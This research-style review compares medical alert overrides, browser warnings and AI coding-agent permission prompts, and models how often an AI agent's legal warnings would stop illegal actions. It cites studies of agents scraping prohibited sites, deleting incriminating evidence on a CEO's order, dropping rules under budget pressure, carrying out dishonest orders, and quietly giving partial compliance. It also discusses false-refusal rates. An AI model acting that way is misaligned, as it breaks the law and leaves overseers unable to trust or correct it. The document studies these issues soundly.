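Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. Most of the studies that measured a result found an improvement, but the exact share is unclear. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* first puts it at 79 percent for process measures, such as whether doctors ordered the right test, and 88 percent for outcomes. It then reports that 11 of 15 studies found an improvement in the delivery of care and only half of the studies of patients' health found a benefit.

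The benefits to patients included fewer blood clots after serious injuries and fewer allergic reactions to drugs. Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops, and hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, where the alerts reminded staff to renew orders for physical restraints, there was no difference. None of the four compared how often the two kinds of alert led to adverse events, so we know more about how well hard stops change behaviour than about whether they are safer.

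The Philadelphia trial is still the standard warning about delays. Bell and colleagues cite it in their 2025 review of prescribing alerts.

### Workarounds

People who can't override an alert may find a way to avoid it. In the review by Powers and colleagues, ten studies asked about users' experiences, and three of them found that users did not accept the hard stops well. In one of these, a hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could complete a note. Doctors did not record it any more often, and some said they had stopped using that type of note to avoid the requirement.

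In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the alert threshold. In the third, doctors had to complete a pain assessment, and many chose the fastest route through it even if that made the record inaccurate or contradictory.

Doctors can also avoid a block by having someone else enter the order. Procop's group kept the softer alert at its regional hospitals partly because many private doctors there might write an order on paper and hand it to a clerk. The clerk would then face the block without the authority or knowledge to deal with it.

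Workarounds can be worse than overrides. An override at least shows that someone went ahead despite a warning, but a doctor who enters a false value to get past a warning leaves a record that looks safe, and other staff may rely on it when treating the patient. *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers, 2022) found that workarounds often put patients at risk even when they seem helpful at first. If overrides fall after a hospital introduces a hard stop, doctors may therefore be prescribing more safely, or they may have found a way around it.

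Hard stops were more popular where hospitals had involved users in the design, responded quickly to complaints and revised the alerts several times. One study in the review attributed good acceptance to the hard stops being rare.

### When a block does more good than harm

A block is worth using if the harm it prevents when the alert is right exceeds the harm it causes when the alert is wrong. Compared with a soft stop, it pays when

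p·s·H > (1 − p)·d·D

where:

- *p* is the share of alerts that concern a truly dangerous order
- *s* is the share of dangerous orders that the block stops but a soft stop would not
- *H* is the average harm prevented by stopping a dangerous order
- *d* is the share of justified orders that the block delays but a soft stop would not
- *D* is the average harm caused by a delay

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an alert appears 1,000 times a year, and 20 percent of the orders it flags are dangerous. With a soft stop, doctors cancel 60 of the 200 dangerous orders. With a block, they cancel 140, so *s* is 40 percent. One dangerous order in 20 would have caused a serious injury. The block also delays 10 percent of the justified orders, and one delay in 50 causes a serious injury. The table compares this alert with one that is right only 5 percent of the time.

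| Per 1,000 alerts | 20% of orders dangerous | 5% of orders dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Extra dangerous orders stopped | 80 | 20 |
| Injuries prevented | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Justified orders delayed | 80 | 95 |
| Injuries caused by delay | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Net effect of the block | 2.4 fewer injuries | 0.9 more injuries |

The same block protects patients in the first case and harms them in the second. With these numbers, the harm it prevents equals the harm it causes when about 9 percent of alerts are right. A hospital therefore needs to choose carefully what to block, for instance by sorting its alerts into tiers.

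It can also reduce the harm the block does by letting doctors get through it faster. If a pharmacist answered immediately and the block delayed only 2 percent of justified orders, the block would break even when 2 percent of alerts were right. But a quicker route might let more dangerous orders through, which would reduce *s*. The inequality also leaves out the time that doctors and pharmacists spend on calls.

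We can roughly repeat this calculation for the Philadelphia trial. If the 44-point difference between the groups applied to patients as well as alerts, the block would have kept about 23 of the 52 patients from receiving the combination, while delaying treatment for four. It would have done more good than harm unless the average delay was about six times as harmful as the combination. This is only a guess, because some patients triggered several alerts and the ten-minute limit was a poor measure of who eventually received both drugs.

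Making an AI agent's legal warnings harder to override could do harm by delaying lawful actions. If a police supervisor already had a warrant to search a kidnapper's phone, even an hour's wait for a second person to approve the override could be dangerous.

Strom recommended using hard stops very sparingly. His example of a suitable case was a pregnant woman being prescribed isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. If the hospital's record of the pregnancy was correct, nearly every such alert would be right, and delaying acne treatment by a few days does little harm.

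## Overrides of other warnings, including AI agents' requests for approval

Doctors may override alerts so often for reasons specific to medicine, such as the patient having already taken the flagged drugs together safely. If so, we would expect people in other settings to respond to warnings differently. An AI coding agent's request for approval is the closest comparison to an AI agent's legal warning, because coding agents already stop and wait for a person who can let them go ahead.

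### Permission prompts in Claude Code

A coding agent writes software by taking actions on the user's computer, such as editing files and running commands. Before some of these actions, it shows a *permission prompt* asking the user to allow or reject the action. Users of Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when the agent presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39 percent of the time.

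The 97 percent figure differs from a clinical override rate because a permission prompt only describes what the agent proposes to do. It doesn't warn that the action is dangerous, as a drug interaction alert does for a particular order. The closest clinical equivalent would be a screen that asked doctors to confirm every order. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and users are right to approve those.

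Anthropic therefore ran an experiment to test whether people stop the dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

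Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) stopped the command. The share was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

This decline is closer to the test of alert fatigue that Ray and colleagues proposed than the clinical studies are, because the researchers knew the right response in advance and could see that response become rarer. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to plant the command, or how many testers saw it late. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were those who clicked fastest, they might have missed the command whenever it appeared.

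Fatigue over the session's 50 prompts also explains only a small part of the failure, since about 83% of testers missed the command early in the session, compared with 95% later. Some may have brought a habit of clicking "yes" from their previous work.

Anthropic published these results to justify a new default setting, in which software reviews most of the agent's actions instead of the user. It therefore had a commercial reason to show that human review works badly. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own projects were at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic calls the commands "clearly dangerous" but doesn't list them.

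The 97 percent approval rate excludes everything the agent did without asking. By June 2026, 62 percent of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### What independent studies found

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) also reports that people often approve actions without close review. It surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type this way. The share for any single type was lower, from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools.

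Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Of these developers, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could injure someone reported more careless approvals for six of the seven types. The exact percentages deserve little weight because volunteers were describing their own behaviour, but there is no sign in these results that higher stakes make people review actions more closely.

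Only 20 percent of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did. In most of these workplaces, probably few people would read a log of approvals.

Users who approve most requests may still be in control, however. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some users may have stopped checking each step because they were watching the work as a whole.

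Other users approve prompts just to dismiss them. In a study of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used the "Always Allow" button for this reason, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise developers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. An agent that learned from such approvals would have the same flaw as an alert filter that learns from doctors' overrides.

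Even a careful user may not learn much from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that script.

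#### Prompts in plain language

People make better approval decisions when the prompt describes the consequences. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans who didn't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 attempted actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them. Each prompt described in ordinary words what the agent would do, including any data, recipient or amount of money involved.

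Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6 percent of the actions that went beyond the task, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. They approved 94.1 percent of the necessary actions. They let the agent phone the airport 88 percent of the time but post publicly about the trip only 21 percent of the time. Each decision took about eight seconds, roughly as long as staff at an American children's hospital kept a typical alert open.

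The plain wording is only one possible reason for the better result. Participants saw 18 prompts, too few for much fatigue. By the study's standard, seven of the 18 should have been refused, so a participant who looked for problems soon found one, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single bad command among many good ones. The stakes also differed, since most people would not consider an unrequested phone call to an airport dangerous.

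Showing fewer prompts didn't help in this study. Another group first chose a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but stopped only about 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the task. Participants had chosen "ask" for 81 percent of the rules, and when the agent asked, they usually said yes.

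Perhaps setting the rules made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups were not fully comparable, though, because Yan added participants to the rule-setting group after the initial random assignment. The day was also simulated, so no real money or messages were at risk. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will direct the attention they save to the remaining prompts.

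#### Mistakes that look like success

Users also judge an agent by whether its work seems to succeed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong in a way that still passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, in some cases because they ran only generic checks that could not have revealed them.

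Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said they didn't look through much of the agent's work "unless it is not working". A user like this would usually miss an illegal action, because an unlawful phone search that finds the evidence seems to have worked. A warning would at least give the user a reason to check.

### Browser warnings

Data from web browsers show that people can heed warnings most of the time. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million security warnings, using data that browsers collect automatically. They measured the *click-through rate*, the share of warnings after which the user continued to the site. This is the browser equivalent of an override rate.

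Firefox users continued past about 10 percent of warnings about malware (harmful software) and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords), while Chrome users continued past about 25 percent. For SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the right site, Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings* gives click-through rates of 33 percent for Firefox and 70 percent for Chrome.

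According to the security company Bitdefender, Akhawe and Felt took the high rate for Chrome's SSL warnings as a sign that design can greatly affect what users do. But people chose their own browser, so Chrome and Firefox users may have differed in technical skill or in the sites they visited. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues ran a better test within Chrome, using six experimental SSL warnings that were shown 130,754 times in total. They varied the images, the style and the number of extra steps before a user could continue, because they thought these features might explain Firefox's lower rate.

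The low rates for malware and phishing came after browsers had, according to Bitdefender, recently replaced toolbar phishing warnings with full-page ones. A full-page warning is hard to miss, but that can't be the only reason people obeyed, because many clinical alerts also halt the task and doctors still override them.

The type of danger probably matters as well. A malware warning appears when there is specific evidence that a site is harmful, while an SSL warning can also appear because the owner of an honest site made a technical mistake. Users who have often seen harmless SSL warnings have good reason to doubt the next one. Heeding a browser warning is also easy if another site will do, whereas a doctor who cancels a drug has to find another treatment.

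What users already know also affects how they respond to a warning. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues report in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that Chrome users clicked through about a fifth of malware warnings and that their responses depended partly on their browsing history.

Akhawe and Felt recommended that designers limit the number of warnings users see, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*. Hospitals usually get the same advice.

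### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A trading error at Citigroup in May 2022 shows that a list of warnings can hide an important one. In 2024, after investigating the error, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the bank's London broker a total of about £61.6 million.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader meant to sell a collection of European shares worth $58 million on the morning of a bank holiday, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. This created an order for $444 billion. The trader then checked the total in a field that normally showed the order's value. The price feed for that field was down, so the software used a price of minus one and displayed minus 58 million, which was close enough to the expected figure to seem right.

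The software then showed a pop-up with 711 warning messages, only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Reading the whole list at one second per line would have taken about 12 minutes. The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose the override without reading to the end.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that 65 of the messages were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The warning about the order's total size was at the bottom of the list. A trader who scrolled down to it would have read only that the software lacked the market data to calculate the size.

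The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up, titled "Final Trade Confirmation", then showed the correct total for the rest, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader clicked "OK". The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 14 minutes later. The bank lost $48 million, and a broad index of European shares briefly fell by just over 4 percent.

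The frequency of the warnings may have contributed. After a smaller incident in 2020, another trader had said that the desk often received such pop-ups because of problems with market data and price limits. According to the PRA, the bank's internal audit had already found in August 2020 that managers did not check whether overrides of soft blocks in this trading system were appropriate.

Review after an override can fail for the same reasons as the original warning. Staff elsewhere in the bank also received warnings while the shares were being sold. One desk, covering for absent colleagues, did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A separate team's software filtered out all but eight of the relevant alerts, and the team emailed the desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

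The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013. The London desk added one with a $4 billion limit 11 days after the error. A limit that high would delay very few legitimate trades on a desk where the intended sale was $58 million.

One incident can't show how often traders ignore warnings, and regulators investigated this one because the trade went wrong. The trader also made a slip rather than deliberately accepting a risk, so the error was more like ordering a drug for the wrong patient than overriding an interaction alert. A clear display of the total should have been enough to correct it.

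### Many small prompts and one considered decision

The next table compares how often people went ahead in each setting. The figures measure different things, so the large gaps are more informative than the exact order.

| What people saw | What it told them | Share who went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts in Claude Code | The agent wants to take this action | 97% |
| One planted dangerous command | The same, with no added warning | 86% |
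| Drug interaction alerts, pooled | These drugs may be harmful together | 80–90% |
| SSL warnings in Chrome, 2013 | The connection may not be secure | 70% |
| Plans in Claude Code | The agent proposes to do the work this way | 61% |
| Actions beyond the task in Yan's study | A plain description of the action | 40% |
| Malware and phishing warnings in Firefox, 2013 | This site may harm you | 10% |

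People went ahead most often when the screen interrupted routine work and was usually a false alarm, or not a warning at all. Hospital clinicians showed the same pattern, though their training and software were different. People stopped most often when the screen was probably right and heeding it caused them little inconvenience.

Users of the same product reject the agent's plans 13 times as often as its permission prompts, so they have not simply formed a habit of agreeing with the agent. A plan describes the work in terms of what the user wants, and users can easily change it before the work begins. A permission prompt may show one line of code in the middle of a task, and rejecting it holds up the work.

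But users can reject a plan for reasons other than danger. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reason, given by 65 percent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34 percent said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users probably also reject many plans because the agent has misunderstood what they want, and they might still approve a harmful plan that does what they asked.

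The Citigroup error also shows that putting the decision on a single screen is not enough. The final confirmation was short and displayed the correct total, but the trader accepted it seconds after dismissing 711 messages. By then the trader had already checked a figure that seemed right, and the confirmation required only an "OK".

The timing of the questions may therefore matter as much as their number. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested this with 48 people who supervised agents on multi-step tasks. Salerno and colleagues report that participants preferred to confirm the work at points along the way instead of only at the end, but this preference doesn't show that they caught more mistakes.

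Researchers could test the difference by putting the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others, after the same number of earlier prompts. If users caught the step more often in the plan, the 39 percent rejection rate would reflect some attention to danger as well as disagreement about how to do the work.

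## What the clinical record predicts about overriding legal warnings

The clinical evidence suggests that a legal warning with a logged override would stop few illegal actions. The argument has four premises:

1. Few of an AI agent's actions are illegal, so most of its legal warnings will be false alarms.
2. People who see mostly false alarms also override many of the correct warnings.
3. The principal is busy, and overriding takes only a few seconds.
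4. An override lets the action go ahead, and the log protects nobody until someone acts on it.

The fourth premise just describes the softer rule, but the other three could be false for some kinds of work. Even if all four are true, the argument may fail because doctors and the people who write drug alerts both want a healthy patient, whereas some principals want the illegal result.

### Would most legal warnings be false?

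Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them illegal, and it warns about 95 percent of the illegal actions and 1 percent of the legal ones. It would give about 9.5 correct warnings and 100 false ones, so only about 9 percent of its warnings would be right.

These numbers are invented, and real agents may be less accurate. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested six agents on scraping, the automated copying of website content. Of 1,895 popular websites, 1,626 explicitly prohibited scraping in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. The researchers told each agent to scrape the sites and recorded how often it declined.

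When the prompt included the full text of both documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to scrape 75.2 percent of the prohibited sites and 1.5 percent of the others. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to scrape 83.6 percent of the prohibited sites and 8.2 percent of the others. If we treat each refusal as a warning and apply these rates to the 10,000 actions, Gemini would give 7.5 correct warnings and 150 false ones. Claude would give 8.4 correct warnings and 819 false ones, so about one in a hundred of its warnings would be correct.

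These estimates are rough because an agent might warn in cases where it wouldn't refuse. They also concern website terms, where the usual risk is a breach of contract, not a crime.

In some kinds of work, though, most warnings would be correct. About 86 percent of the websites in the study prohibited scraping. An agent with Gemini's accuracy that checked them all would give about 1,223 correct warnings and four false ones. The first premise is plausible for an office assistant that mostly answers email, but wrong for an agent whose main task is usually prohibited.

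#### Agents that don't warn

The agent also has to give the warning. When simply told to scrape the page, five of the six agents almost never declined to scrape a prohibited site. Imperial and colleagues examined a sample of violations and found that agents had given a reason for fewer than half. In about 70 percent of the cases where the agent gave a reason, it had found no restriction in robots.txt and disregarded the terms of service. An agent that misreads the rules this way would find nothing to warn the user about.

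Other agents recognise the problem but go ahead anyway. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) simulated a chief executive who told agents to delete messages that would incriminate the company. Most of the models usually obeyed. Claude Sonnet 4 either told him the instructions were illegal or tried to warn employees or the authorities. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) also reports that agents tend to put the task ahead of the law.

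Pressure from a principal can make an agent less likely to give a warning. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to buy toner under an environmental rule that required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Many models dropped the rule when a manager authorised an exception or stressed the budget. A principal who knew this could therefore use similar pressure to prevent a warning.

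### How often would people override a correct warning?

We can use Nanji's inpatient study to estimate how often clinicians override alerts they should heed, which the overall override rate doesn't measure. Clinicians in the study accepted about 267 of every 1,000 alerts and wrongly overrode about 293. If they were right to accept all 267, they should have heeded about 560 alerts and overrode 52 percent of them. If some of the accepted alerts were unnecessary, the share was higher.

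More than half of the alerts in that calculation should have been followed. People might do worse with legal warnings if only 9 percent of them are correct.

The most direct evidence on legal warnings is more encouraging. Imperial and colleagues also asked 180 people to decide, one website at a time, whether to press a button to scrape it. People declined to scrape 48.9 percent of the prohibited sites when the law wasn't mentioned, and 65.1 percent when they saw links to the site's rules and a strong warning that scraping might break the law. The roughly 35 percent they scraped despite the warning is far below the usual override rate for drug alerts.

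The participants were study recruits given random websites, not employees who needed the data for a deadline. Each saw only 15 sites, too few to cause much fatigue. They were also generally cautious, and declined to scrape 45.8 percent of the permitted sites after the same warning. It is better to treat 35 percent as an optimistic estimate for people who don't know the rule and have little reason to break it.

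### Mistaken and knowing principals

A *mistaken principal* doesn't realise that an action is illegal, while a *knowing principal* does. Suppose two police supervisors tell an agent to search a suspect's phone without a valid warrant. One thinks last month's warrant is still in force. The other knows there is no warrant and wants the evidence anyway. Only the first supervisor would learn anything useful from a warning that the search is illegal.

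The clinical studies are mainly about people like the first supervisor. A doctor who overrides the warfarin alert may know about the interaction, but she doesn't want the patient to bleed. To predict what the second supervisor would do, we need experiments in which people gain by breaking a rule.

#### Advice to be honest

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. The researchers paid a random tenth of the participants according to the number they reported, from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six. Honest reports would average 3.5. Before rolling, most participants read short advice, written by another person or an AI model, that encouraged them to be honest or to lie.

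| Advice | Average report, AI advice | Average report, human advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Be honest | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Report a higher number | 4.59 | 4.58 |

The figures are for participants who did not know who had written the advice. Telling them made no detectable difference.

Advice to lie made people less honest, but advice to be honest had no clear effect. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), an earlier experiment, found the same pattern. The average was 4.22 both for people who read AI advice to be honest and for people who read no advice.

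Everyone who lies about a die roll knows that it's a lie, so this is evidence about principals who know they are breaking a rule. It suggests that reminding people of a rule does little once they have decided to break it. However, the 2023 result is imprecise, with a confidence interval for the effect of the AI's honesty advice that runs from a reduction of 0.28 to an increase of 0.31. Reports without advice were only 0.48 above the honest average, so the advice could have removed more than half of the exaggeration.

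The advice was also weaker than a legal warning because people read it before they rolled the die, rather than when they were about to lie, and because nobody could catch them. An override log would record the principal's name when they made the decision.

Advice to lie may have worked because it gave people an excuse. Participants who read it rated lying as more justifiable than those who read advice to be honest (41 versus 28 on a 100-point scale). A menu of override reasons could have a similar effect. For example, an agent might warn that a search appears illegal, then give the user an excuse by listing "urgent operational need" as a reason to continue.

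#### Delegating the dishonest task

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how people behave when they can cheat through a machine. Participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, and some instructed a simple program that reported for them. Two experiments, with 597 and 801 people, produced very similar results.

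| How people gave the instruction | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the program which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated most when they didn't have to say exactly how. The 15 percent figure makes the dial look somewhat worse than it was, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible.

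Some of the instructions that people wrote in their own words showed the same pattern. Scientific American quotes one participant in a tax game: "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." Another, in the die-roll task, told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

The second writer hopes for a dishonest result but hasn't ordered one, so he doesn't fit neatly into either group. A legal warning might work unusually well on him, because the agent would have to say it was about to file a false report and ask whether to continue. He would then have to explicitly order the false report or give up the money. The gap between 15 and 75 percent honesty suggests that many people would back down at that point. But the two figures come from different people, and nobody in the experiments received a warning after giving a vague instruction.

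This is a reason for hope that medicine doesn't offer, because a doctor who orders two drugs has already said exactly what she wants.

In the same experiments, human agents fully carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of openly dishonest orders, even though refusing cost them money. Four large language models carried out about 95 percent of such orders in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax game, where the tax went to the Red Cross. An agent that warned its principal and then obeyed would therefore still do less to prevent dishonest acts than many human employees would.

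Köbis and colleagues found that telling models they were "not permitted" to misreport the rolls made them obey fewer dishonest orders. They gave these messages only to the models, so the results don't show how a principal would respond if an agent objected.

### Would the log deter anyone?

An override log might deter a principal who knowingly breaks the law more than it deters a doctor. O'Keefe and colleagues point out in the workshop proceedings that many offences depend on what the person knew or intended. A supervisor who overrides a warning about a missing warrant would find it hard to claim later that he didn't know he needed one. A doctor's override may embarrass her or come up in a lawsuit, but she is usually doing something the law allows.

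The die-roll experiments hint that observation matters. Leib's participants rolled in private and exaggerated on average, while 95 percent of those who reported for themselves in Köbis's experiments were honest. Köbis's participants saw their rolls on a computer screen, and the researchers note that people tend to report more honestly in this version of the task. The comparison is weak because the payments in Köbis's experiments were also much smaller, at 6 cents or less per roll.

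Government principals have less reason to worry about legal consequences. O'Keefe and colleagues note that officials may have legal immunity, employers who cover their legal costs, and the prospect of a pardon. The log may deter nobody if the person who reads it also works for the supervisor.

A principal who does fear the log has several ways to protect himself without obeying the law:

- He can give a false reason that would make the action lawful, such as "a judge has issued a warrant".
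- He can phrase the instruction vaguely, so that the agent doesn't recognise the problem.
- He can use another agent that doesn't warn or keep a log.

As in Leuven, somebody would have to check the reasons against the facts, for instance by finding out whether the warrant existed. Otherwise, the log might only improve the principal's wording.

A log could even make violations easier to excuse. Okamoto and colleagues cite a study of day-care centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. Parents were then late more often, because they saw the fine as the price of being late. A principal might likewise see the override as the approved procedure for breaking a rule. The same paper found a comparable effect in some AI agents. With a firmly worded rule and no stated penalty, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a certified supplier. When the rule also carried a small, unlikely fine,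 it did so only 34 percent of the time.

Agents may leave better evidence of a violation than their principals do. In 96 percent of more than 6,000 violations, the agent mentioned the rule it was breaking in its stated reasoning. An auditor could search for those cases even if the principal's explanation was useless.

### Explanations and lawful alternatives

A drug alert shows fixed text, but an AI agent can explain which law applies, answer questions and suggest a lawful way to get the same result. For example, it could offer to draft a warrant application and start the search once a judge approves the warrant.

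This should help a mistaken principal, who wants to stay within the law and may only need to know how. In the ScrapeBench experiment, people who read a site's terms of service declined to scrape 67.1 percent of the prohibited sites, compared with 55.7 percent for those who didn't. But people chose whether to read the terms, so the readers may have been more careful to begin with.

Several studies have measured what people think of an AI that objects. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 54 people read about robots that received unsafe commands and rated their trust in them on a seven-point scale. Robots that obeyed averaged 2.84, while robots that refused and proposed a safer alternative averaged 6.20. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that people were slightly more willing to buy athletic shoes when an AI, rather than a human, checked that the manufacturing was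 ethical.

These people judged an AI that enforced rules on somebody else. They had nothing to gain from the unsafe command or the unethical factory, so a supervisor who wants the phone searched might feel differently.

Conversation may also be more persuasive than a notice. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot that discussed an immoral event with people for about five minutes and tried to shift their rating of it. But the study measured moral judgments, and people can agree that an act is wrong and still do it. The chatbot also argued in whichever direction it was told to, so the same kind of persuasion could help someone feel better about a bad decision.

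The workshop participants considered a gentler approach, in which the agent responds with empathy and calms the situation when a user asks it to break the law. The agent might then be so tactful that it never clearly objects. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes "partial compliance", in which a model gives harmless general information without saying that it has declined the request. This would be a poor substitute for a legal warning, because the principal might not notice it and the log would contain no decision.

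### The person who clicks

An assistant who operates the agent for a manager may ignore its warnings, as the junior doctors did on the Sydney ward rounds. A mistaken manager would then never hear about the warning, and the log would record the override under the assistant's name.

If the manager knows an instruction is illegal, the assistant might be an advantage. Human agents in Köbis's experiments often refused blatantly dishonest orders, even when refusing cost them money. An assistant who learns from the AI agent that an instruction is illegal may also refuse to click, particularly if her own name goes in the log. But she may fear losing her job, which is worth much more than the few cents at stake in a die-roll game.

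A rule could reduce the problem by requiring the agent to send the warning to whoever gave the original order. That may be difficult if the agent takes instructions from several people or through other agents.

### How many illegal actions would survive?

We can combine these considerations in a simple model:

surviving illegal actions = *I* × [(1 − *Se*) + *Se* × ((1 − *k*) × *m* + *k* × *w*)]

where:

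- *I* is the number of illegal actions that principals instruct or the agent plans
- *Se* is the agent's sensitivity
- *k* is the share of illegal actions whose principals know that they are illegal
- *m* is the probability that a mistaken principal overrides a correct warning
- *w* is the probability that a knowing principal does so

The first term in the square brackets covers illegal actions that the agent misses, and the second covers those that go ahead after a warning.

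Of the 10 illegal actions in the earlier example, the agent correctly warns about 9.5 and misses 0.5. If half of the principals know that their action is illegal and half are mistaken, each group receives 4.75 warnings. The mistaken principals override 70 percent of theirs, so 3.3 illegal actions go ahead. The knowing principals override 90 percent of theirs, which adds 4.3. With the 0.5 that the agent missed, 8.1 of the 10 illegal actions go ahead.

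Specificity affects the formula through *m*, because mistaken principals are more likely to believe warnings that are usually right. A knowing principal already knows whether the action is illegal, so *w* stays at 90 percent. The next table assumes that *m* is 90 percent when almost every warning is false, 70 percent when about one in eleven is right, and 50 percent when about half are right. The last value is based on the estimate from Nanji's clinical data, and the other two are guesses.

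| Specificity | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right | Survivors if 20% of illegal actions are knowing | Survivors if 50% are knowing | Survivors if 80% are knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 999 | 1% | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 9% | 7.5 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 49% | 6.0 | 7.2 | 8.3 |

Raising specificity from 99 to 99.9 percent prevents 1.5 more illegal actions if most principals are mistaken, but only 0.4 more if most are knowing. At a specificity of 99 percent, a log that frightened people enough to reduce *w* from 90 to 50 percent would prevent 0.8 more illegal actions if most principals are mistaken and 3.0 more if most are knowing. An organisation therefore needs some idea of why its people break the law before it decides what to improve.

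The forecast doesn't depend heavily on the guess for mistaken principals. If they overrode only 35 percent of correct warnings, as in the ScrapeBench experiment, 6.4 of the 10 illegal actions would still go ahead when half came from knowing principals. The guess for knowing principals affects the forecast about as much, and there is even less evidence for it.

An agent that refused every action it judged illegal would let through only the 0.5 illegal actions it missed. At a specificity of 99 percent, it would also block 100 lawful actions that the softer rule would let principals proceed with. In the example where half the illegal actions are knowing, refusal prevents 7.6 more of them than the softer rule, so it is the better rule if an average illegal action does more than about 13 times as much harm as blocking a lawful one. Searching a phone without a warrant could easily do that much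 harm, but scraping a public web page against the site's terms often wouldn't.

This comparison somewhat favours the softer rule, because it assumes that no lawful principal gives up after a false warning. It also leaves out principals who get around a refusal by using another agent.

### Which clinical designs should carry over?

The table gives a forecast for each of the main clinical designs. The last column is the confidence that the evidence seems to justify.

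| Design | Mistaken principals | Knowing principals | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer, better-targeted warnings | Fewer harmful overrides | Little change | Moderate |
| Tiers of severity | Fewer harmful overrides at the top tier | Little change unless the top tier blocks | Low to moderate |
| Filter trained on past overrides | Loses useful warnings | Hides the laws they break most | High |
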